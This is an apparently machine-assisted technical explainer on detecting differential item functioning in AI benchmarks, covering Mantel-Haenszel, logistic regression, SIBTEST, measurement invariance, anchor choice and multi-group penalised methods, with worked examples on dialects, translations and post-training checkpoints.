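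The conversion in step 4 makes the index symmetric, so odds ratios of 2 and 0.5 become −1.63 and +1.63. It also puts the index on the scale that the testing organisation ETS uses for item difficulty. A negative index means the item is harder for the focal group. The item's index falls from −0.31 to −1.65.

The ETS classes combine size with statistical significance. As *Checking Equity* describes them, they are:

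| Class | Rule | Size of DIF |
|---|---|---|
| A | Δ is not significantly different from 0, or is smaller than 1 in size | Negligible |
| B | Everything else | Moderate |
| C | Δ is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1 in size | Large |

Sizes of 1 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of 1.53 and 1.89 when an item favours the reference group. The item moves from class A before post-training to class B afterwards. Its index after post-training is beyond 1.5, but with a standard error of 0.63 it would have to reach about 2.04 to be significantly beyond 1. Briggs gives a simplified rule that uses only size and would put the item in class C.

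A class B rating is therefore weak reassurance when the sample is small. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that even in large samples the demanding rule for class C often detects few of the items it should.

### What to match on, and how many flags to expect

Wide bands can make items appear to have DIF when they don't. If the reference group is more able overall, its members will also tend to be more able within a wide band, and they will do better on every item. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer people in each band. Briggs used ten bands for about 1,500 students.

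Under the Rasch model, it is better to include the item being tested in the matching score, even though the item then influences its own test. Among people with the same total, the chance of having got a particular item right doesn't depend on ability, so a difference in ability between the groups can't produce a false flag. If analysts leave the item out, the more able group keeps a small advantage on it at every score. The choice makes little difference on a long test.

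Briggs's example shows that matching can change which items appear to favour one group. On a 31-item mathematics test, boys and girls differed by more than 5 percentage points on eight items, all in favour of boys. After matching, only two of these were in class B. Another item, with a raw difference of only 3 points, was also in class B, but in favour of girls. No item was in class C.

Eight of the 31 items in this example were significant at the 5% level, but testing many items produces false alarms. *Checking Equity* recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/31, the second with 2 × 0.05/31, and so on. The item with the largest p-value that falls below its limit is significant, as are all items with smaller p-values. In Briggs's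 data, four items remain significant after the correction. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study of college admission tests, adds that when the share of flagged items is near 5%, many of the flags could be due to chance.

### A newly flagged item may not have changed

An evaluator who sees the item move from class A to class B might report that post-training introduced DIF. That repeats the mistake of comparing two separate significance tests. The correct test compares the two odds ratios directly:

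z = (ln α₁ − ln α₀) / √(SE₁² + SE₀²) = (0.70 − 0.13) / √(0.27² + 0.26²) = 1.5

This is below the conventional threshold of 1.96. The odds ratio after post-training is 1.77 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 3.7, so the data are compatible both with no change and with the odds ratio more than tripling. To detect a change of this size with 80% power, the evaluator would need about 500 users per group at each checkpoint, or 2,000 users in total instead of 600.

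The formula assumes that different people used each checkpoint. If the same people used both, the errors at the two checkpoints are correlated, and the evaluator should estimate the standard error by resampling people at random, keeping all of each person's data together.

The evaluator should test for change on every item, or on a set chosen beforehand, and correct for the number of tests. If the evaluator tests only the items flagged at the later checkpoint, the estimated changes will be too large on average, because some of those items crossed the threshold by chance in that sample.

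The reference group's success on this item rose from 43% to 60%, and the focal group's from 41% to 47%. The two groups are spread evenly over the score bands at both checkpoints, so their overall performance is similar. If a larger study confirmed this change, it would show that the focal group had fallen behind on this item compared with the rest of the test. That would be a reason to read the item and the model's answers to it, but it wouldn't show that the model had become less capable for focal users.

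### Logistic regression

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure can miss non-uniform DIF, because score bands that favour different groups can cancel and leave a pooled odds ratio near 1. Logistic regression tests for this directly. It also uses each person's exact score instead of a band. The model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

where P is the chance of a right answer, S is the matching score, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The analyst fits three versions:

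- Score only. People with equal scores have the same chance of success, whichever group they belong to.
- Score and group. If adding β₂ improves the fit significantly, the item has uniform DIF.
- Score, group and their product. If adding β₃ improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

On the item with the largest DIF in Briggs's test, adding the group term improved the fit far more than chance would explain (p = 0.00002), while adding the product term did almost nothing (p = 0.96). The item was harder for girls by about the same amount in logits at every score. In the invented item above, the odds ratio after post-training rises from 1.7 in the low band to 2.8 in the high band. With 50 people per group in each band, the differences between bands are well within chance, so they are weak evidence of non-uniform DIF.

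With thousands of users, even trivial DIF becomes statistically significant, so the analyst also needs an effect size. One is the odds ratio e^β₂, which gives the focal group's odds relative to the reference group's, so it is the inverse of α. Another is the increase in R² from adding the two group terms, where R² measures how well the model predicts the answers. Zeinfeld and colleagues require an increase of at least 0.035. R² has several versions for yes-or-no outcomes, which give different values for the same data, so a report should name the version it uses.

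#### Adding the checkpoint to the model

To test whether DIF changed, the evaluator pools the data from both checkpoints and adds T, which is 0 before post-training and 1 after it:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG + T(γ₀ + γ₁S + γ₂G + γ₃SG)

| Term | What a value other than zero means |
|---|---|
| γ₀ | The item became easier or harder for the reference group at the same score |
| γ₁ | The item became better or worse at separating strong from weak reference users |
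| γ₂ | Uniform DIF changed |
| γ₃ | Non-uniform DIF changed |

A joint test of γ₂ and γ₃ shows whether either kind of DIF changed. The evaluator should first subtract the average from the scores, because γ₂ describes the change at S = 0, and hardly anyone scores zero on the original scale. For the invented item, with score bands in place of S and no product terms, γ₂ is about −0.57 with a standard error of 0.37, which agrees with the Mantel-Haenszel result.

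A DIF analysis can easily test the wrong term. *Reliability*, another chapter of Stanford's *AI Measurement Science*, suggests using DIF to compare base models with models trained on human feedback. That comparison concerns γ₀ and γ₁. It can show that post-training made an item unusually easy, perhaps because the training data included it, but it can't detect unequal changes across user groups because it doesn't include any. Educational researchers make the same kind of comparison between cohorts. In one study that *Checking Equity* describes, three items in a questionnaire about interest in health science shifted over time. Those items asked whether students wanted to spend more time learning science, while most of the others asked about the science they were already doing.

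When the same people take a test twice, researchers can examine how each person's answer to each item changed. Martinková, Hladká and Potužníková (2020), in *Is academic tracking related to gains in learning competence?*, did this with Czech pupils in academic and non-academic schools. They first matched the two groups on background characteristics, because academic schools select stronger pupils. Each pupil's answers to an item follow one of four patterns: wrong twice, right twice, wrong then right, or right then wrong. The researchers then used regression to test whether the groups differed in these patterns. This method, called DIF in change, can find differences in gains on single items even when the groups' total scores rise equally, according to *Differential Item Functioning in Change (DIF-C) with ordinal items*, a guide from the free test-analysis program ShinyItemAnalysis.

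If an evaluator using this method matches users only on their scores with the earlier checkpoint, a group that gains more overall will tend to gain more on most items. The method will then flag many items that have no DIF in the usual sense. Matching on the score at each checkpoint, as in the regression above, avoids this.

### Items that separate humans from chatbots

The groups in a DIF analysis can be AI models as well as people. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, compares OpenAI's models with Anthropic's after matching them on ability. Zeinfeld and colleagues used humans as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group to find exam questions that chatbots answer unusually well or badly.

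Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took each of two tests 20 times. One was a 22-question chemistry test, also taken by 931 high-school students, and the other was the 40-question mathematics section of a university entrance exam, also taken by more than 4,800 people. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 entrance exam questions for differential functioning. Logistic regression with a threshold for R² flagged 10 on each test.

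Logistic regression flagged 20 questions, and the Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged all of them in the opposite direction. A reversed label is a likelier explanation than the paper's view that the methods disagree. On one chemistry question, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were correct, although the two groups did about equally well overall. Yet the Mantel-Haenszel results list this question as favouring chatbots. The label is easy to reverse because some programs divide the reference group's odds by the focal group's and others do the opposite. Checking one flagged item against the raw percentages will usually reveal the error.

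Zeinfeld and colleagues also ran a placebo test worth copying. They replaced the chatbots with a random sample of humans, so that any flagged question had to be a false alarm, and repeated this 50 times for each exam. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test it repeatedly flagged three questions, all very weakly correlated with the rest of the test. The researchers therefore recommend logistic regression for questions whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least 0.20.

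They also concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure was too noisy to use alone. That seems harsh, because on the entrance exam it raised about 67 false alarms in 2,000 placebo tests, or 3%, fewer than a 5% significance level allows. Logistic regression probably raised fewer because its threshold for effect size was stricter.

The placebo test also can't detect every problem. Its groups were made up of different humans, whereas the chatbot group consisted of six systems answering repeatedly. Twenty runs of one chatbot are much more alike than 20 students' answers, so the real comparison has less independent information than the placebo comparison. To adapt the placebo test to post-training, an evaluator can randomly split the reference users into two groups at each checkpoint, test for a change in DIF, and repeat this many times. The test should flag about 5% of items.

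After the statistical analysis, two chemistry experts read the flagged questions. They thought chatbots did better on questions that followed formal rules or contained a trap based on a common misconception, and students did better on those that depended on diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. These explanations are plausible but untested. The experts knew which group each question favoured before they read it, and they didn't compare the flagged questions with the others. An evaluator who asks dialect speakers why an item shows DIF should include some unflagged items and hide the statistical results from the speakers.

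### SIBTEST

Shealy and Stout's SIBTEST (1993) divides the test in two. One part contains the suspect items, and the other contains items that the analyst believes to be free of DIF. The analyst matches people on the second part, then averages the difference between the groups' scores on the first:

β = Σ wₖ(Rₖ − Fₖ)

Rₖ and Fₖ are the two groups' average scores on the suspect items among people with matching score k, and wₖ is the share of people with that score. Because scores contain error, members of a group that is more able overall tend to be slightly more able than members of the other group with the same observed score. The method adjusts Rₖ and Fₖ to correct for this bias.

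β is easy to explain because it is in percentage points. With the three bands and no adjustment, the invented item's β is 2.7 points before post-training and 13.3 after. Under a common rule, a significant difference of at least 8.8 points is large, so the item would be in class C here, although it is in class B under ETS's rule. The change of 10.7 points is again about 1.5 standard errors from zero.

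SIBTEST can also test several items together. If ten items contain a grammatical feature that the later checkpoint may misread, the evaluator can test them as one group. Effects too small to detect on each item can then add up to a detectable one. The evaluator should choose the items by their wording, not by their results.

A test for differential item functioning (DIF) depends heavily on the items used to match the groups. *Analytic Selection of a Valid Subtest for DIF Analysis* tested a program that picks these items automatically. In simulations, the program was only slightly more likely to put items with uniform DIF among the suspect items than among the matching items.

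### When many items have DIF

A matching score built from biased items is biased too. Suppose some items are harder for the focal group by 1 logit, which should give each of those items an index of −2.35. These items lower focal users' totals, so focal users are more able than reference users with the same total. They therefore do better than those reference users on the sound items, and the biased items look less biased than they are. If a share f of the items have this DIF and all items are about equally difficult, the biased items will appear harder for the focal group by only (1 − f) logits, and the sound items will appear easier by f logits.

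| Share of items with DIF | Index on items with DIF | Index on items without DIF |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.1 | +0.2 |
| 40% | −1.4 | +0.9 |
| 50% | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| 80% | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| 100% | 0 | (none left) |

If half the items are biased against the same group, the two halves look equally biased in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the responses which half is sound. If 80% are biased, the DIF test flags the sound items and passes the biased ones. If all of them are biased, it flags nothing, and the DIF looks like a difference in ability.

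The usual remedy is purification, also called refinement. The analyst tests every item, removes the flagged ones from the matching score, and tests every item again with the new score. The analyst repeats this until two rounds in a row flag the same items. Briggs describes a program called lordif that keeps the flagged items but estimates their difficulty separately for each group. It then recalculates everyone's ability and repeats the tests. It can also simulate data without DIF to see how large its statistics become by chance.

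Purification works if the first round flags mostly the right items. With DIF in 40% of the items, the biased items have an index of −1.4 and the unbiased ones +0.9, so a threshold of 1 removes only the biased items. With DIF in 80%, purification removes the unbiased items and makes the error worse. Zwick found that purification improves detection when DIF mostly favours one group but can reduce it when DIF is balanced. Balanced DIF largely cancels in the total, so removing items mainly makes the matching score less precise. She recommends purification when the pattern is not known in advance.

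Translation can shift the difficulty of some items much more than others. Dhar and colleagues ranked the 250 items of MGSM by difficulty in each of 11 languages. The standard deviation of an item's rank across languages averaged 48.5 places, ranging from 2.8 for the most stable item to 91.8 for the least. Some of this variation may come from translation errors like those Peter and colleagues found in MGSM. When Dhar and colleagues tested the items for DIF, they aligned each language with English using the quarter of items whose ranks varied least, instead of matching on total scores. Their results therefore depend on that choice of anchor items.

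Post-training could produce differential item functioning in many items at once if it made a model misread a common feature of a dialect. An evaluator who suspects this should match users on a measure from outside the test, such as their scores on a separate exam taken without the model. However, those scores reflect only the users' own skill.

### When the same models answer both forms

The methods described so far compare different people. If the examinees are models, each one can answer both the standard and the dialect form of an item, and its two answers form a pair. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure and ordinary logistic regression would wrongly treat these answers as coming from separate examinees.

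McNemar's test compares paired results, here each model's answers to the standard and dialect forms of an item. It uses only the models that got exactly one form right. Suppose 40 models answer both forms, and 14 get only the standard form right while 4 get only the dialect form right. If the forms were equally hard for these models, those 18 would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

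This shows that the models do worse on the dialect form, but it doesn't show DIF. Let a model's ability be θₛ with standard items and θ_d with dialect items, and let the dialect wording make this particular item harder by d. Under the Rasch model,

P(only standard right) / P(only dialect right) = e^(θₛ − θ_d + d)

The item's baseline difficulty cancels, leaving the sum of impact, θₛ − θ_d, and DIF, d. Here the ratio is 14/4, or 3.5. If the other items also have ratios of about 3.5, the models are weaker in the dialect generally, and this item has no DIF. If the others have ratios of about 1.2, this item has DIF, which multiplies its ratio by about 2.9 (3.5/1.2).

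Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. They used tests like McNemar's to find questions that models answered in one language but not in the other. They note that this isn't DIF in the conventional sense, because it doesn't adjust for an underlying trait. The adjustment would matter in their data because models failed to give a usable answer to 17.2% of the English questions and 9.5% of the Chinese ones, so a typical question would tend to show a language difference too. The five repeats also aren't independent, and the 45 pairs for each question come from only nine models.

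Conditional logistic regression extends McNemar's test to many items at once. It compares answers only within the same model, so each model's overall ability cancels out. The evaluator can include one term for the dialect form in general and a separate one for each item's dialect form. The general term absorbs the impact, and the item terms estimate DIF relative to the anchor items. If several models are tested before and after post-training, letting these terms differ by checkpoint tests whether the DIF on an item changed, provided that the standard errors account for the dependence between each model's two checkpoints.

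## Testing whether one scale holds across groups and checkpoints

Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) compare each item with the rest of the test, so they can't show whether the test as a whole puts everyone on the same scale. To compare changes in ability, an evaluator needs one scale for four cells: the reference and focal groups, each before and after post-training. The usual check is to fit one statistical model to all four cells, force more and more of its parameters to be equal across cells, and see whether it still fits. Svetina Valdivia, Huang and Botter (2024) note in *Detecting differential item functioning in presence of multilevel data* that researchers often do this with multiple-group factor analysis, which models the responses of several groups together.

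### Three levels of invariance

The two-parameter model is easier to use here as a straight line in logits, the form given in NCME's *Differential Item Functioning Slides* (2025), from the National Council on Measurement in Education:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = λθ + ν

The loading λ (lambda) is the discrimination a, and the intercept ν (nu) is −ab, so a higher intercept means an easier item. An item with a = 2 and b = 0.2 has a loading of 2 and an intercept of −0.4. When a grader gives marks on a scale, each item has several thresholds instead of one intercept.

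At first, every item has its own loading and intercept in every cell. The evaluator then adds constraints in this order:

| Level | What must be equal in all four cells | What the evaluator may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | The number of abilities, and which items depend on which | Nothing numerical, but the test seems to measure the same kind of thing in each cell |
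| Equal loadings (metric) | Each item's λ | How widely ability varies, and how it relates to other measures |
| Equal intercepts (scalar) | Each item's ν as well | Mean ability, and changes in it |

The structure could differ if, for example, answers to all the standard items depended on one ability, but answers to the dialect items depended on two, arithmetic and understanding the dialect. A single mean would then reflect different abilities in different cells.

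Equal loadings aren't enough for comparing means. If μ is the mean ability in a cell, the average log-odds of success on an item there are λμ + ν. Wallin and Huang (2026), in a review also titled *Differential Item Functioning*, show that adding any amount c to μ and subtracting λc from each item's intercept leaves every predicted response unchanged. A model with free intercepts therefore can't distinguish a gain in ability from all the items getting easier. Holding one item's intercept equal across cells is enough to prevent this, because changing a cell's mean then changes the predictions for that item.

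Once the means are on one scale, the unequal change in ability is

U_θ = (μ_F1 − μ_F0) − (μ_R1 − μ_R0)

where F and R are the focal and reference groups, and 0 and 1 are the checkpoints. Analysts usually fix the reference group's mean before post-training at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, which sets the unit. If the reference group's mean rises from 0 to 0.8 and the focal group's from −0.4 to −0.1, U_θ is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. Its standard error has to allow for correlations between the four estimates, which all depend on the same items. If the same people use both checkpoints, the model should also give each person two correlated abilities. Fits like these need hundreds of examinees per cell, which is rarely possible when the examinees are language models.

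### Which shifts distort an unequal change

Requiring equal intercepts in all four cells is stricter than U_θ needs. Let G be 1 for the focal group and T be 1 after post-training, as in the regression for single items. The intercept of item j then has four parts:

ν_j + α_jG + β_jT + δ_jGT

The table shows roughly what happens when an evaluator ignores one of these shifts and the shifts on different items don't cancel.

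| Shift | Example | Final gap | Each group's own gain | Unequal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α: the item is harder for the focal group at both checkpoints | An awkward translation | Distorted | Sound | Sound |
| β: the item becomes easier for both groups | The answer leaked into the training data in both languages | Sound | Distorted | Sound |
| δ: the item becomes harder for the focal group only | The later checkpoint misreads a dialect phrase | Distorted | Distorted for the focal group | Distorted |

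If the answer leaked in English alone, the shift belongs in the last row, because the item became easier for the reference group only.

An evaluator interested only in the unequal change can therefore let every item have its own α and β, and test whether the δ's are zero. This model lets them estimate U_θ, but not the final gap or each group's gain, because changes in α and β can offset changes in either.

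### Fit comparisons and their cut-offs

Each added constraint makes the model fit a little worse, so the evaluator has to decide how much worse is acceptable. The formal test compares the likelihoods of the two models:

G² = 2(ln L_looser − ln L_stricter)

With 20 items and four cells, the model has 160 parameters at the first level, 103 at the second and 46 at the third, so each step removes 57. If the extra constraints are true, G² averages about 57 and exceeds 75.6 only 5% of the time. Setting only the δ's to zero in the equal-loadings model removes 19 parameters.

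With thousands of examinees, this test rejects constraints that are wrong by trivial amounts, and with few examinees it misses serious errors. Many researchers therefore use changes in two fit indices instead. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a model that fits well and 0 for one that fits no better than treating the items as unrelated. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's simplicity, and lower values are better. By a common convention, the stricter model is acceptable if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

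These cut-offs come from simulations, mostly with two groups and responses on a continuous scale, so they may not suit four cells of right-or-wrong answers. They also assess model fit, which can improve even as the error in U_θ grows. Suppose 30% of the items shift by 1 logit for the focal group after post-training. If half of those items become easier and half harder, the shifts cancel and U_θ is about right. If all of them become harder, U_θ is off by about 0.3 logits, but the model fits better because it absorbs the average shift into ability. The squared errors then sum to 2.1 for every ten items, compared with 3.0 when the shifts cancel. If every item shifted by 1 logit in the same direction, the model would fit perfectly and U_θ would be off by the whole logit.

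Cut-offs for single items have similar problems. The root mean square deviation (RMSD) is the typical distance, in units of probability, between an item's actual curve in one cell and the curve it would have under invariance. In *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning*, Engels, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) report that published cut-offs range from 0.05 to 0.20. The RMSD tends to be too high in small samples, and badly fitting items can raise the RMSD of items that fit well.

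The result can depend on the method. *Differential item functioning between English, German, and Spanish PROMIS® physical function ceiling items* describes 272 analyses of the same 35 questions about physical abilities, such as lifting a heavy bag. The analyses flagged anywhere from none of the questions to all 35, depending on the method and criterion. Every analysis that flagged more than ten used a likelihood-ratio criterion. An evaluator should therefore calculate U_θ under several defensible sets of constraints and report how much it varies, as well as whether a model passed a cut-off.

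### Five items with two explanations

Suppose a test has five items, each with a loading of 1. Post-training raises the reference group's log-odds of success by 0.8 on every item and the focal group's by 0.3. The focal group has therefore gained 0.5 logits less than the reference group on each item.

The responses can't show whether the focal group's ability fell behind by 0.5 logits or all five items became 0.5 logits harder for it, and the same is true of any shift that affects every item equally. A DIF test flags nothing in either case. The model with equal intercepts also fits perfectly and estimates U_θ as −0.5.

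Now suppose the focal group gains 0.3 on items 1 to 4, as before, but 0.8 on item 5. Two explanations fit these results exactly:

| Explanation | Unequal change in ability | Items 1 to 4, for the focal group | Item 5, for the focal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability fell behind and one item became easier | −0.5 | Unchanged | 0.5 easier |
| Ability kept pace and four items became harder | 0 | 0.5 harder | Unchanged |

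All the mixtures between these explanations predict the same responses too, such as an unequal change of −0.25 with four items 0.25 harder and one 0.25 easier, so more examinees wouldn't help. The data establish only that item 5 moved by 0.5 logits relative to the others. Wallin and Huang likewise note that such comparisons between pairs of items show that two items no longer behave alike, but not which one is responsible.

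Choosing an anchor item selects one of the explanations. If the anchor itself has DIF, the model still produces estimates, but they are biased. In Wallin and Huang's five-item example, three items have no DIF and two are easier for the focal group, by 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who anchors on the item that is 0.8 easier assumes it has no DIF, and so concludes that the three DIF-free items are each 0.8 harder for the focal group. The analyst also overestimates the focal group's mean ability by 0.8, and cannot detect either error from the responses.

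### Choosing anchors on outside grounds

The deciding evidence therefore has to come from somewhere other than the scores. For an unequal change, the assumption is that post-training didn't alter the item's DIF, and several kinds of evidence bear on that:

- Speakers of both varieties can read the items without seeing any results and pick those whose wording gives the model little to misread, such as short problems written mostly in numerals.
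- The evaluator can check the training data for each item in each group's form, because a leak in one form changes its DIF.
- The model's written reasoning can help. If both checkpoints restate a problem correctly in both forms, a misread phrase is an unlikely reason for a lower score on it.

When a model works alone, items worded identically in both forms give the checkpoint the same prompt twice, so any difference between the groups' results on them is chance. Using these items as anchors therefore sets U_θ to zero in advance and counts every loss on the dialect items as DIF. That is reasonable only if understanding the dialect isn't part of the ability the evaluator chose to measure.

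Using more anchors reduces the error from a bad one. If one of four anchors becomes 0.5 logits harder for the focal group, U_θ is off by about 0.13, while with 20 anchors the error is about 0.03. More anchors also make the estimate more precise. But finding 20 items that reviewers can vouch for is much harder than finding four, and a shared cause, such as a grammatical feature the later checkpoint misreads, may affect many of them at once.

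Many analysts choose anchors from the responses instead. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students on the same exam and shows that the choice of anchor strongly affected which items the statistical tests flagged. With one item as the anchor, only three others differed substantially between the groups. The analysis also used an automatic rule that picks the anchor based on how unevenly the group differences are spread over the items, which means choosing the scale on which the results look simplest.

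Stepwise selection, which includes purifying a matching score, has further problems. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) points out that the final anchors may depend on the starting set and on whether the procedure adds or removes items. Later tests also treat the anchors as known, so their error rates may be higher than stated. Engels and colleagues add that if a procedure never retests flagged items, an early false alarm is permanent and can lead to others, because fewer anchors remain to fix the scale.

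### Estimating the scale without known anchors

If the evaluator can't vouch for particular items, an assumption about the overall pattern of DIF has to replace the anchors. Several methods do this:

- Partial invariance keeps the intercepts equal for items that pass a DIF test and lets the others differ. The unflagged items serve as anchors. Two can be enough in theory, but Engels and colleagues kept at least three to make the estimates more stable.
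- Approximate invariance lets every intercept differ a little. It gives the differences a prior distribution centred on zero, so large differences count as unlikely.
- Alignment starts from the model with the same structure and no equal parameters. It then chooses each cell's mean and standard deviation so that most items differ very little between cells and a few differ a lot. This doesn't change the predicted responses, so the fit can't show whether the chosen scale is right.
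- Penalised estimation fits everything in one step but subtracts a penalty for each difference between groups. Small differences shrink to exactly zero, and those items become the anchors.

Applied to the five items, these assumptions give different answers:

| Assumption about changes in DIF | Estimated unequal change in ability |
|---|---|
| Item 5 didn't change | 0 |
| Item 1 didn't change | −0.5 |
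| The changes average zero | −0.4 |
| The changes are small and centred on zero | About −0.4 |
| The sum of the absolute changes is as small as possible | −0.5 |
| A few items changed a lot and the rest hardly at all | −0.5 |

The fifth row amounts to taking the median of the five losses, and the last row is the idea behind alignment. Alignment's usual loss function is roughly the square root of each difference, summed over the items. The total is 0.71 if only item 5 changed by 0.5, and 2.83 if the other four did. Alignment favors the smaller total, so it attributes the loss to ability. It would do this even if four of the five items contained a phrase that the later checkpoint misreads.

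Engels and colleagues simulated how well such methods recover a change in mean ability between two occasions, with 20 or 40 items and 500 to 2,500 examinees on each occasion. The true gain was 1.0. In the hardest condition, 30% of the items became easier by 1 logit on the second occasion. With 20 items, the estimates of the gain were too high by these amounts:

| Method | 500 examinees | 2,500 examinees |
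|---|---|---|
| Treat all items as unchanged | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Keep the item parameters from the first occasion | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Flag items with likelihood-ratio tests, then link on the rest | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Flag items with an RMSD above 0.05, repeatedly | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Robust linking, which gives outlying items little weight | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalised estimation | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When the shifts cancelled out, treating all items as unchanged barely biased the mean but distorted the estimated spread of ability. Smaller shifts were harder to handle. With shifts of 0.5 logits on 30% of the items and 500 examinees, even robust linking and penalised estimation overestimated the gain by 0.05.

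The table somewhat overstates how well the better methods perform, because the researchers tried 126 versions and kept the best of each type according to its bias in this same hard condition with 2,500 examinees. Robust and penalised methods also assume that most items are unchanged, and at least 70% were unchanged in every condition. If most of the dialect items changed in the same way, these methods would fail just as purification does.

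### Many user groups at once

An evaluator who tests six dialects at two checkpoints has 12 groups, one for each combination, and 66 pairs of groups to compare. Older penalised methods compare every group with one reference group. Lyu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty*, show that the choice of reference group can change which items have DIF. Two focal groups may also differ a lot from each other even if each differs only slightly from the reference group.

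Their method penalises the difference between every pair of groups, for loadings and intercepts alike:

penalty = w Σ min(|difference|, τ), summed over all items and all pairs of groups

Here w sets the strength of the penalty and τ is a cap. Suppose four groups' estimates for one sound item are 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0. The differences from the first group add up to 0.2, while the differences between all six pairs add up to 0.6. The larger total pushes the estimates more strongly toward equality, so the method is more likely to identify the item as sound and use it as an anchor. Without the cap, the penalty would keep growing with the size of a real difference and pull large effects toward zero, so part of the DIF would be absorbed into ability or other items.

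Lyu and colleagues tested this on simulated ten-item tests. The results below are for intercepts, with DIF in four items and 500 respondents per group.

| Penalty | Three groups: differences found | Three groups: false flags | Ten groups: differences found | Ten groups: false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped, all pairs | 99% | 3% | 91% | 6% |
| Uncapped, all pairs | 99% | 33% | 95% | 28% |
| Levels off, one reference group | 98% | 3% | 73% | 2% |
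| Uncapped, one reference group | 71% | 43% | 32% | 19% |

With three groups, limiting the penalty on large differences mattered most. With ten, comparing all pairs also helped to find many more of the real differences. Differences in loadings were much harder to find, and the capped pairwise penalty detected only 35% of them with ten groups.

On real data, the method found some DIF in all 19 science items from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, across ten countries and economies. Most pairs of these differed on more than ten items. When no item is free of DIF across all groups, an evaluator has to look for anchors within pairs or smaller sets of groups. In an adaptive English test, the method flagged 27 of 234 items across 12 groups defined by native language and gender, with DIF concentrated in the two Mandarin-speaking groups. An older method that uses one reference group found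 a similar pattern only when the reference was not one of those two groups.

For studying post-training, the most useful output is how the method groups the cells for each item. If it puts the focal group after post-training by itself and the other three cells together, the pattern matches DIF created by post-training. If it separates the two groups but puts each group's two checkpoints together, the DIF existed before post-training. The statistical model assumes that each cell contains different people, so an evaluator who tests the same people at both checkpoints would have to extend it.

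The method still doesn't solve the identification problem. Lyu and colleagues note that the same responses can arise if one group has a lower mean and 40% of the items favour it, or if the groups have equal means and the other 60% of the items favour the other group. Penalised methods select the first explanation because it has fewer items that favour one group.

*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, uses another penalty, the group exponential lasso. It penalises an item's DIF effects as a set but can select individual subgroups within it, so clear DIF in some subgroups makes a small effect in another easier to detect. In simulations, it detected small effects that an ordinary penalty missed. *Differential item functioning detection across multiple groups* (Battauz, 2025) puts the groups on one scale and looks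 for DIF in the same step, so the DIF results don't depend on a scale fixed beforehand.

The dissertation also treats prompt settings, such as the order of the answer options, as groups. It analyses the answers of five open-weight models under 6,005 combinations of settings. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and a small set of tasks became unusually hard or easy under particular settings, apparently because the tasks were ambiguous. A setting, like a dialect, can change both the difficulty of a task and the model's ability to do it, so separating the two effects again requires assumptions.

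### How 100 models respond to translated items

The study by Dhar and colleagues is the largest application of anchors to language versions of AI benchmarks. Besides MGSM, it covers Global MMLU, a translated exam in many subjects, with 103 models and 400 questions in each of seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

Their test for DIF had four steps:

1. Fit the one-parameter model separately in each language, which gives every item a difficulty in every language.
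2. Take as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. For MGSM, these were 63 items.
3. Use the anchors to line up each language's scale with the English one. If the anchors came out 0.4 logits harder in Swahili on average, an item that was 1.5 logits harder would have a shift of 1.1.
4. Test each remaining item's shift, with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for the number of tests.

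| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with DIF against English, on average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of the shift | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

Dhar and colleagues estimate that the average shift changes the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on an item of medium difficulty, and by about 38 points among flagged items. Swahili tied with Telugu for the highest rate of DIF on MGSM and had the highest rate on Global MMLU, where it accounts for much of the average. The rate in the other five languages was between 21% and 27%.

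These percentages leave out the anchors. On MGSM, 48.3% of the 187 tested items is about 90 items, or 36% of the whole benchmark.

The rates also varied by subject, from 23.5% in the humanities to 45.1% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). This is surprising, because the difficulty rankings of science questions agreed better across languages than those of other subjects. More of the STEM questions may have been of middling difficulty for these models, which would give their shifts smaller standard errors and make it easier for them to reach significance.

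The anchors are the weakest part of the method. According to an appendix to the study, the usual way of matching examinees on ability is ill-defined here, because the language itself affects how well a model performs. Using anchors avoids this matching but assumes that items with stable ranks kept their difficulty. A stable rank is weak evidence of that, because if a language made every item 0.5 logits harder, the ranks would stay the same and the method would count the whole loss as lower ability.

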